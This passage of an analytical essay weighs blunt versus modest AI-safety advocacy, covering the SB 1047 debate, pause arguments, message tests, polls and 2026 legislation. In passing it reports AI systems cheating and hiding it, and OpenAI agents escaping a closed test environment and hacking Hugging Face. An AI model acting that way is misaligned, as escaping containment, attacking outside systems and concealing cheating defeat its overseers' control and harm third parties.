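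Soares had advised the bill's drafters, some of whom were his friends, to name the extinction threat and ask for strong rules. One of these friends took Governor Gavin Newsom's veto as proof that this advice was "dead wrong", since a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares thought the message had not gotten through. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put the United States behind China, and to J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the big technology companies. Both men talked about AI as if it were an ordinary young industry. Soares concluded that politicians had seen the bill as regulatory capture, in which established companies use regulation to keep out competitors. He admitted that he and his friend had each made the evidence fit what they already believed, so it didn't favor either view.

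In the discussion under the essay, Shlegeris objected that a more restrictive bill would have been easier to attack and that fewer people would have seen it as a step in the right direction. He asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger. He said the AI companies and venture capitalists who lobbied against it, and who he thought had probably persuaded Newsom, certainly would not have. He agreed that the Overton window in Washington had moved since then, but put this down almost entirely to AI systems becoming more capable.

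Soares answered that he had wanted a different bill, not the same one with a few more restrictions. His would have said openly that it addressed a looming danger described by scientists and industry leaders. He recalled telling the drafters that this would make the bill less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he admitted that hindsight might be distorting his memory. He thought the real bill's effect on that conversation had been somewhere between neutral and quite bad. It may have turned Cruz and Vance against regulation and hardened the opposition of Democrats such as Newsom and Nancy Pelosi. It also encouraged people to think that annual reports could more or less deal with the problem.

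Soares and Shlegeris are partly answering different questions. Shlegeris focuses on whether a bill passes, and Soares largely concedes that point. Later events also favour the drafters, because in 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower transparency bill from the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Soares cares more about what a bill teaches people, and the success of a milder law doesn't settle that. Another commenter concluded, more harshly, that it would have been better to propose no bill if a clear and strong one could not pass.

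Soares replied that congressional staff had been receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023, and that blunt advocates had since done much to shift the Overton window. He thought stories of AI systems cheating and then hiding it had helped at least as much as new AI capabilities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had both come out by the time of those first meetings, which weakens the early date as evidence. Advocacy and capabilities increased together, and the history of one bill is not enough to separate their effects.

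### People who put the risk at 25%

Soares complained that people who worry about AI argue over whether the risk is 25% or 90% and sound uncertain in front of officials. He said nearly all of them agree that the race to superintelligence is reckless and that the world would be better off if it stopped. One commenter replied that this agreement is weaker than it looks. If the risk is 25%, the commenter argued, a "stop" coalition would make many possible futures much worse, so the commenter could not honestly tell people that the race is ridiculous and should stop without saying what the coalition ought to do. The commenter compared this to Iranian leftists who confidently argued that the Shah's regime had to end. They were in some sense right, but it was a bad slogan because so much depended on how the regime ended.

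Another commenter pointed out that people with this view often make the opposite mistake. They privately wish everyone would stop, but outsiders hear them call stopping naive. The first commenter accepted this and promised to say more consistently that companies obviously shouldn't be doing it.

That exchange shows that candor-first communication does not always lead to a demand for a full shutdown. A person who thinks the risk is 25% and says so plainly is as candid as Yudkowsky, and may sincerely ask for less. Soares's idea of courage even covers someone who builds AI and openly says that all AI companies, ideally, should shut down. Shlegeris agreed that advocates should state their concerns plainly and without embarrassment. He objected only to their treating a contested claim as obvious, because listeners then feel the speaker thinks they are stupid and become less willing to explain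 why they disagree.

People also disagree about how bad a clumsy halt would be. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) argued that regulating AI too much would do minuscule harm compared with regulating it too little. Grace, who led the 2024 survey of AI researchers, expects badly designed rules mostly to slow AI down by accident, and sees little risk that humanity would stop and then forget to start again. She compared this worry to that of a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they never get warm again.

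In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) argues that a pause would never end, because nobody will be able to prove that alignment is solved. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so he thinks careful companies would be giving up their lead too early. Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent. Grace has a good answer to people who fear lost progress, but less of one to the Iranian comparison, where the fear is that some ways of stopping would turn out much worse than others.

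### Barnett's complaint about predictions

Barnett replied to MIRI's communications strategy soon after its publication in 2024. He praised its honesty but questioned whether MIRI's confidence was justified. He argued that a model of the world that supports sweeping claims about the end of humanity should also yield new predictions about the years before it, so that others can test the model. Yudkowsky had said that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps on the way. Barnett called this a cop-out, because in most fields the near future is easier to forecast than the distant one.

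MIRI's defenders offered counterexamples. Scientists can say something about the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather in two months, and anyone can predict that a strong chess engine will beat a human without being able to predict its moves. Another commenter noted that climate models that reach 2100 also produce forecasts for 2040 and 2070. Barnett added that chemists can predict where a reaction will settle because they have strong theory and a lot of data. He had seen no comparable theory or data for AI, let alone any showing that everyone would end up dead.

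Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, gave a more careful defence. He said that a theory is untestable only in comparison with another theory. If MIRI's view and Barnett's lead to the same predictions until the very end, then Barnett's is just as untestable, and Barnett should simply say that he finds his own more plausible to begin with. Kokotajlo is right about the logic, but his argument does little to help MIRI politically. MIRI wants legislators to accept enormous sacrifices, and its near-certainty of extinction still rests on theoretical arguments that they cannot check against events. Barnett readily excused Kokotajlo himself from the charge of untestability, because Kokotajlo had published detailed forecasts for the next few years.

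A change in MIRI's tone would not win Barnett over, however. A former MIRI researcher asked why his estimate of the risk, somewhere below 20%, wasn't enough to make him want a shutdown. Barnett said he expected AI to give people alive today much longer lives and far greater wealth, and that these benefits outweighed the danger. He also thought most of the risk would come long after people had gradually handed control to AI systems, so a pause now would barely reduce it.

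### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a narrow bill would cut extinction risk by 1 percentage point and that a worldwide treaty would cut it by 50. If the bill's supporters ask for nothing more, it has a 40% chance of passing. If they also state the full demand, its chance falls to 20%. Their candor therefore costs 0.20 × 1 = 0.2 points of expected risk reduction. To break even, it must raise the treaty's chance by *g*, where

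*g* × 50 = 0.2, so *g* = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points.

For someone who thinks the treaty could cut risk by only 5 points, perhaps because the whole risk is about 5%, *g* = 0.2 / 5 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points, ten times as much. The first advocate can think a treaty very unlikely and still find plain speech worthwhile if it helps a little, while the second has to believe that plain speech noticeably changes world politics.

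The threshold depends on how much more the treaty would achieve than the bill. If the second advocate also thought that the bill would cut risk by only 0.1 points, the threshold would fall back to 0.4. In practice, people with moderate risk estimates often think that alignment is manageable and that limited rules would remove a fair share of the risk, while MIRI thinks such rules would remove almost none. This pushes the two sides further apart than their risk estimates alone would.

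The example also treats the bill and the treaty as independent, which neither side believes. Clark expects that governments which learn to measure AI will make better decisions later. If passing the bill would raise the treaty's chance by 1 percentage point, then making the bill 20 points less likely lowers the treaty's chance by 0.2 points, and the first advocate's threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Soares suspects that weak bills teach people the wrong lesson. If passing this one would instead lower the treaty's chance by 2 points, then making it 20 points less likely raises the treaty's chance by 0.4 points, and plain speech meets the original threshold without persuading anyone. Nobody can measure effects this small, so advocates on both sides have to rely on judgement.

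### "Against SURA"

In the autumn of 2026 Alexander applied similar reasoning to the people who build AI. His essay *Against SURA* criticises a position he calls "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". The position, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, is that companies which take alignment seriously must stop even if their rivals race on, that their employees should quit whatever their role, and that a country which understands the danger should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if China continues.

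Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause, but he thinks it will probably fail. He thinks many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on a fallback he calls Plan C, in which the more careful companies build up a lead, pause among themselves when AI is about to become truly dangerous, and use the lead to work on safety. He argues that telling careful people to leave those companies sacrifices Plan C for a better chance at Plan A, and he suspects it doesn't even help Plan A. MIRI's full demand belongs under Plan A, but his argument applies to MIRI to the extent that its campaigns persuade people that no decent person can work at an AI company.

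Mowshowitz agreed that the fallback matters and called this Alexander's best point. But he thought that although the world should work on both plans, not every person or group had to. Some could demand a stop while others prepared for failure, and he expected reasonable versions of the demand to help both plans. That would justify MIRI in asking for the full halt while other organisations work on smaller measures.

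In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) complained that Alexander had picked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. A company could announce that it had stopped capability research, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody followed. Alexander's objections have much less force against such a pause. Irving also doubted that a company would find it easier to promise a pause on condition that others join, because it would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do. Advocates can therefore ask for something between a reporting bill and a worldwide ban, though the more modest-sounding request is not always easier to get.

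Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected to the fallback itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) wrote that Plan C sounds thoughtful but in practice amounts to the same thing as openly nationalistic calls to win the race, because both rest on the idea that we are the good guys and so should get there first. He applied a rule he had learned from Alexander's older essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. If every company that considers itself careful speeds up, the result is a race. He added that someone who has just learned what the builders believe naturally wonders whether they are "some kind of death cult". Shlegeris had made a related point in 2025, when he said that the number of safety advocates who work at AI companies undermines the warning more than any quarrel over percentages does.

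Alexander, quoted in Ben Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), answered that he had repeatedly said he wanted a mutual pause, but saw no reason to press the better side to surrender when bargaining fails. He considers war evil, but wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. Pace preferred to compare the company to citizens in an imagined Mexico where drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government. The citizens arm to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. A government that had stopped the cartels would hardly reward them. Pace thinks a company building superintelligence, unlike the Ukrainian army, threatens to destroy the people it defends, however good its intentions. Which comparison fits depends on how likely a careful company is to solve alignment with the lead it has, and MIRI and Alexander disagree about that far more than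 about whether a global pause would be good.

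## What evidence shows whether blunt demands or modest ones work better?

Advocates choose how plainly to describe the danger and how much to ask for. These choices are separate, since a campaigner can warn of extinction and request only an audit law, or call for a halt while talking mostly about jobs. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on AI advocacy that varies the two independently. The evidence comes from advocates' own records, message tests, studies of other movements, polls and the politics of 2026, and most of it concerns the warning rather than the demand.

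### What advocates report

In 2025, Soares asked seven national security professionals to endorse MIRI's book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People he reached through a slight personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, mostly responded well too. Cold emails to celebrities such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey got few replies. Most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, including the members of Congress who praised the book in private.

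Five out of seven is a high rate among people MIRI particularly wanted to reach. But Soares chose whom to ask, and his attempt to keep a table of every approach "devolved into chaos", so the overall rate is unknown. He also had no milder book to compare with this one. Endorsers can think the warning is important without wanting a worldwide halt. A friend who had helped draft SB 1047 said the endorsements slightly contradicted their picture of the Overton window, but added that bluntness working in 2025 did not mean it would have worked in 2023. The endorsements and the dinner where Soares met an official more worried than the advocates both suggest that some influential people are more open to the warning than advocates expect.

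ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, has kept better records. Its staff meet lawmakers and tell them about extinction risk "without mincing words". By March 2026, it had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries, as well as more than 90 congressional offices in the United States (ControlAI, 2026).

The most detailed figures are for Britain and come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post co-written by lgonza on the Effective Altruism Forum. It counts 125 politicians who had signed ControlAI's statement by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. About three staff did the work, starting with no contacts in parliament. Roughly 48.5% of the politicians they met who were not already supporters later signed.

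The post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and places it among the fastest at winning politicians' support. ControlAI won over about 70 MPs and peers a year at Westminster, compared with about 45 for Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill. But the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on European Union membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, and only about half of ControlAI's 93 supporters are MPs. The People's Pledge had well-connected leaders and a public that already favoured a referendum. Two members of a group that works with ControlAI wrote the post. Politicians who accept a meeting are also probably more open to the subject than those who don't.

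ControlAI's statement is blunter about the danger than about the remedy. It cites Nobel laureates, scientists and heads of AI companies on the risk of extinction, and warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. But its signatories ask only that Britain keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems. The signatures therefore support Soares's advice to name the danger, but they don't show that as many politicians would have signed the full demand. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, went further and proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down datacenters or AI systems in an emergency, which resembles the national half of MIRI's off-switch.

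### Tests of messages

In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk about the book at Harvard. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions too. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed the same anonymous survey before and after. Kestin and Soares (2026) reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 respondents who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 percentage points. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

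The result for newcomers is what MIRI would hope for. But these people had chosen to attend an evening talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of them already agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority. They answered immediately after hearing the speaker, who also co-authored the study. The study had no comparison group that heard a milder talk, and the survey did not ask about a halt.

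Blunt messages did worse in a larger test. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans various combinations of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and asked which were the most and least compelling. They wanted to know what would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

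This method only ranks messages against one another, so extinction could come last and still move people. Three messages per theme is also very few, and a single unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. A popular theme also doesn't necessarily create pressure for a law. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own jobs with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

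Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. If the second explanation is right, a real incident should make the warning easier to accept. Such an incident occurred the following summer, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

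Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held before and after that news. Conservative and liberal men and women recorded their reactions while listening to a script about AI risk. In late July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the Hugging Face story, and talk of catastrophic risk no longer came across as fearmongering. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

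Engagious gave no sample sizes and also changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the risk sounds like science fiction. It is therefore hard to say how much of the change came from the incident. In July, participants had supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies Engagious recommends include government testing, incident reports and an emergency "kill switch" at each company. Advocates of measures like these may not need the extinction argument. This doesn't contradict MIRI's claim that people must understand the danger before they will accept a halt, because Engagious did not test a halt. Its closest finding was that some conservative men feared nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

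### Lessons from other movements

MIRI might also help indirectly, by making smaller requests look reasonable. Researchers have studied this radical flank effect mostly in the climate and animal-rights movements. In two online experiments published in 2022, with 2,772 participants, a moderate group gained support when its movement also had a radical wing. The gain came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, not from a radical agenda. In November 2022 the protest group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the motorway around London. In surveys of 1,415 people before and after, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth.

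Other experiments complicate this. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch and colleagues (2024) gave participants invented newspaper articles about a movement that was peaceful, violent or a mixture of the two. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in their first experiment and reduced support for the radicals in their second. *They're going too far* reports a pre-registered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults and concludes that moderate climate activists gain support by distancing themselves from radicals. That fits Leicht's view that moderates benefit only if the public can tell them from radicals.

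These results don't transfer easily to MIRI. The experiments mainly concern how protesters behave, whereas MIRI publishes books and draft treaties and asks for something extreme. If the 2022 finding holds for AI, the size of MIRI's demand will not by itself make moderates more popular. The contrast also depends on people knowing that both radical and moderate groups exist, and far fewer people can name an AI safety group than a climate group. All of these studies measured public sympathy, which is only loosely connected to how legislators vote.

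### What polls measure

In October 2026, AP-NORC reported that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Neither figure measures support for a shutdown. A person who thinks AI is moving too fast may want safety tests, slower releases or protection for workers. Someone who fears for human survival may still fear China more, or doubt that any government could enforce a ban. People can also support a pause without being very worried about AI. In 2023, researchers estimated that 51% of American adults would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose it, although 72% worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life. Support from people who aren't very worried may not last once they hear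 arguments about the drawbacks of a halt, let alone about airstrikes.

A more relevant poll, conducted for the Future of Life Institute (2025), found that most Americans thought developers should either never build AI at the level of human experts or build it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable. But this majority combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would let companies go ahead once the tests came out well, so it could include both Yudkowsky and the sponsor of a modest testing bill.

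Politicians also care how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. Trippenbach and colleagues used a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

### What politicians did in 2026

The year's first calls for a ban came from Britain, well before the summer's incidents. On 8 January, a member of the House of Lords urged the government to acknowledge the extinction threat, prevent superintelligence in Britain and push for an international ban, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 2026). Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a debate on an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026). In June, more than 30 Canadian MPs and senators backed a similar international ban, according to AI Governance Tracker's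 *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*.

In September, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office announced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban. TIME covered the trend in Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Two weeks later it published an op-ed with a title nearly as blunt as Yudkowsky's, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), by Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI.

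In Britain, Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September to prohibit the development and use of superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Bills of this kind very rarely become law. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to pursue an international agreement. The government refused, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. ControlAI's milder statement had 93 signatories at Westminster by May, so the larger demand did not deter most of its potential supporters.

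Governments have adopted much less. In September six leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and by December they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Burnham took up the G20 idea but proposed a compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks instead of a ban. His government had already told MLex that it was open to narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

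Supporters of incremental requests can fairly say that only modest ones have produced any agreement. MIRI can reply that these agreements are voluntary promises, the sort of result it predicted. A large demand may also have made the smaller ones easier to accept, but nobody can observe what governments would have done without it.

The American bills offer a slightly better comparison. On the day Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the milder Stop Rogue AI Act, which Common Dreams described as a plan for voluntary guidelines on deploying AI agents. By November Casar was talking about a "skinny bill" against AI that repeatedly builds better AI, which he thought might win some Republican support. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that the original bill would outlaw any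 system with even one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research. Since the sponsors had said that today's models can already do this, the bill would apparently ban existing frontier AI. That gives opponents an easy argument, although it is no defect on MIRI's premises. Casar's move supports Shlegeris's view that a narrower bill attracts more votes, but Casar was able to negotiate down from a ban only because he had proposed one first.

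### The part events played

Stronger models and the summer's incidents could explain much of this change without advocacy. In an August letter to three AI companies, quoted in Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026), Sanders cited AI systems that had escaped human control and the creation of potentially dangerous viruses. In September, world leaders at the United Nations called for the superintelligence race to slow down. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said the situation needed practical solutions.

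Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic probably mattered less to the bills. His post saying that AI's builders think it could kill everyone by 2030 appeared on 8 September, five days after Sanders announced his bill and on the day Sobel introduced his. It got more than 150 million views in two days. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) attributed its spread partly to the Hugging Face incident and partly to Coxon's confident tone and the quick agreement of Anthropic's head of alignment. Coxon had also given up his Anthropic shares, which made it hard to accuse him of seeking profit. But he proposed no law, and Forlini complained that he left readers frightened with nothing to do. His post is evidence that a blunt warning can spread widely under the right conditions, but it has little bearing on whether blunt demands work.

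Events cannot explain all the support for a prohibition, because the British peers and Canadian lawmakers had asked for one before the Hugging Face story broke. ControlAI had spent more than a year recruiting politicians in Britain and had a bill ready when the news made the danger easier to believe. Still, there is better evidence that incidents persuaded people than that advocacy did. Engagious saw reactions change when it added the story, and Sanders cited the incidents as his reason.

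*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates how the two can work together. The writer, who works for an AI safety organisation, had found MIRI's book underwhelming and its story of an AI escaping from a lab increasingly silly. After the OpenAI agents did something similar, the post described the world as heading for a serious loss of control unless society responds. One person's change of mind is weak evidence of how others would react. But this writer had been reading Yudkowsky since at least 2022 and recognised in the incident what he had warned about, whereas someone who had never encountered the argument might have seen only another hacking story.
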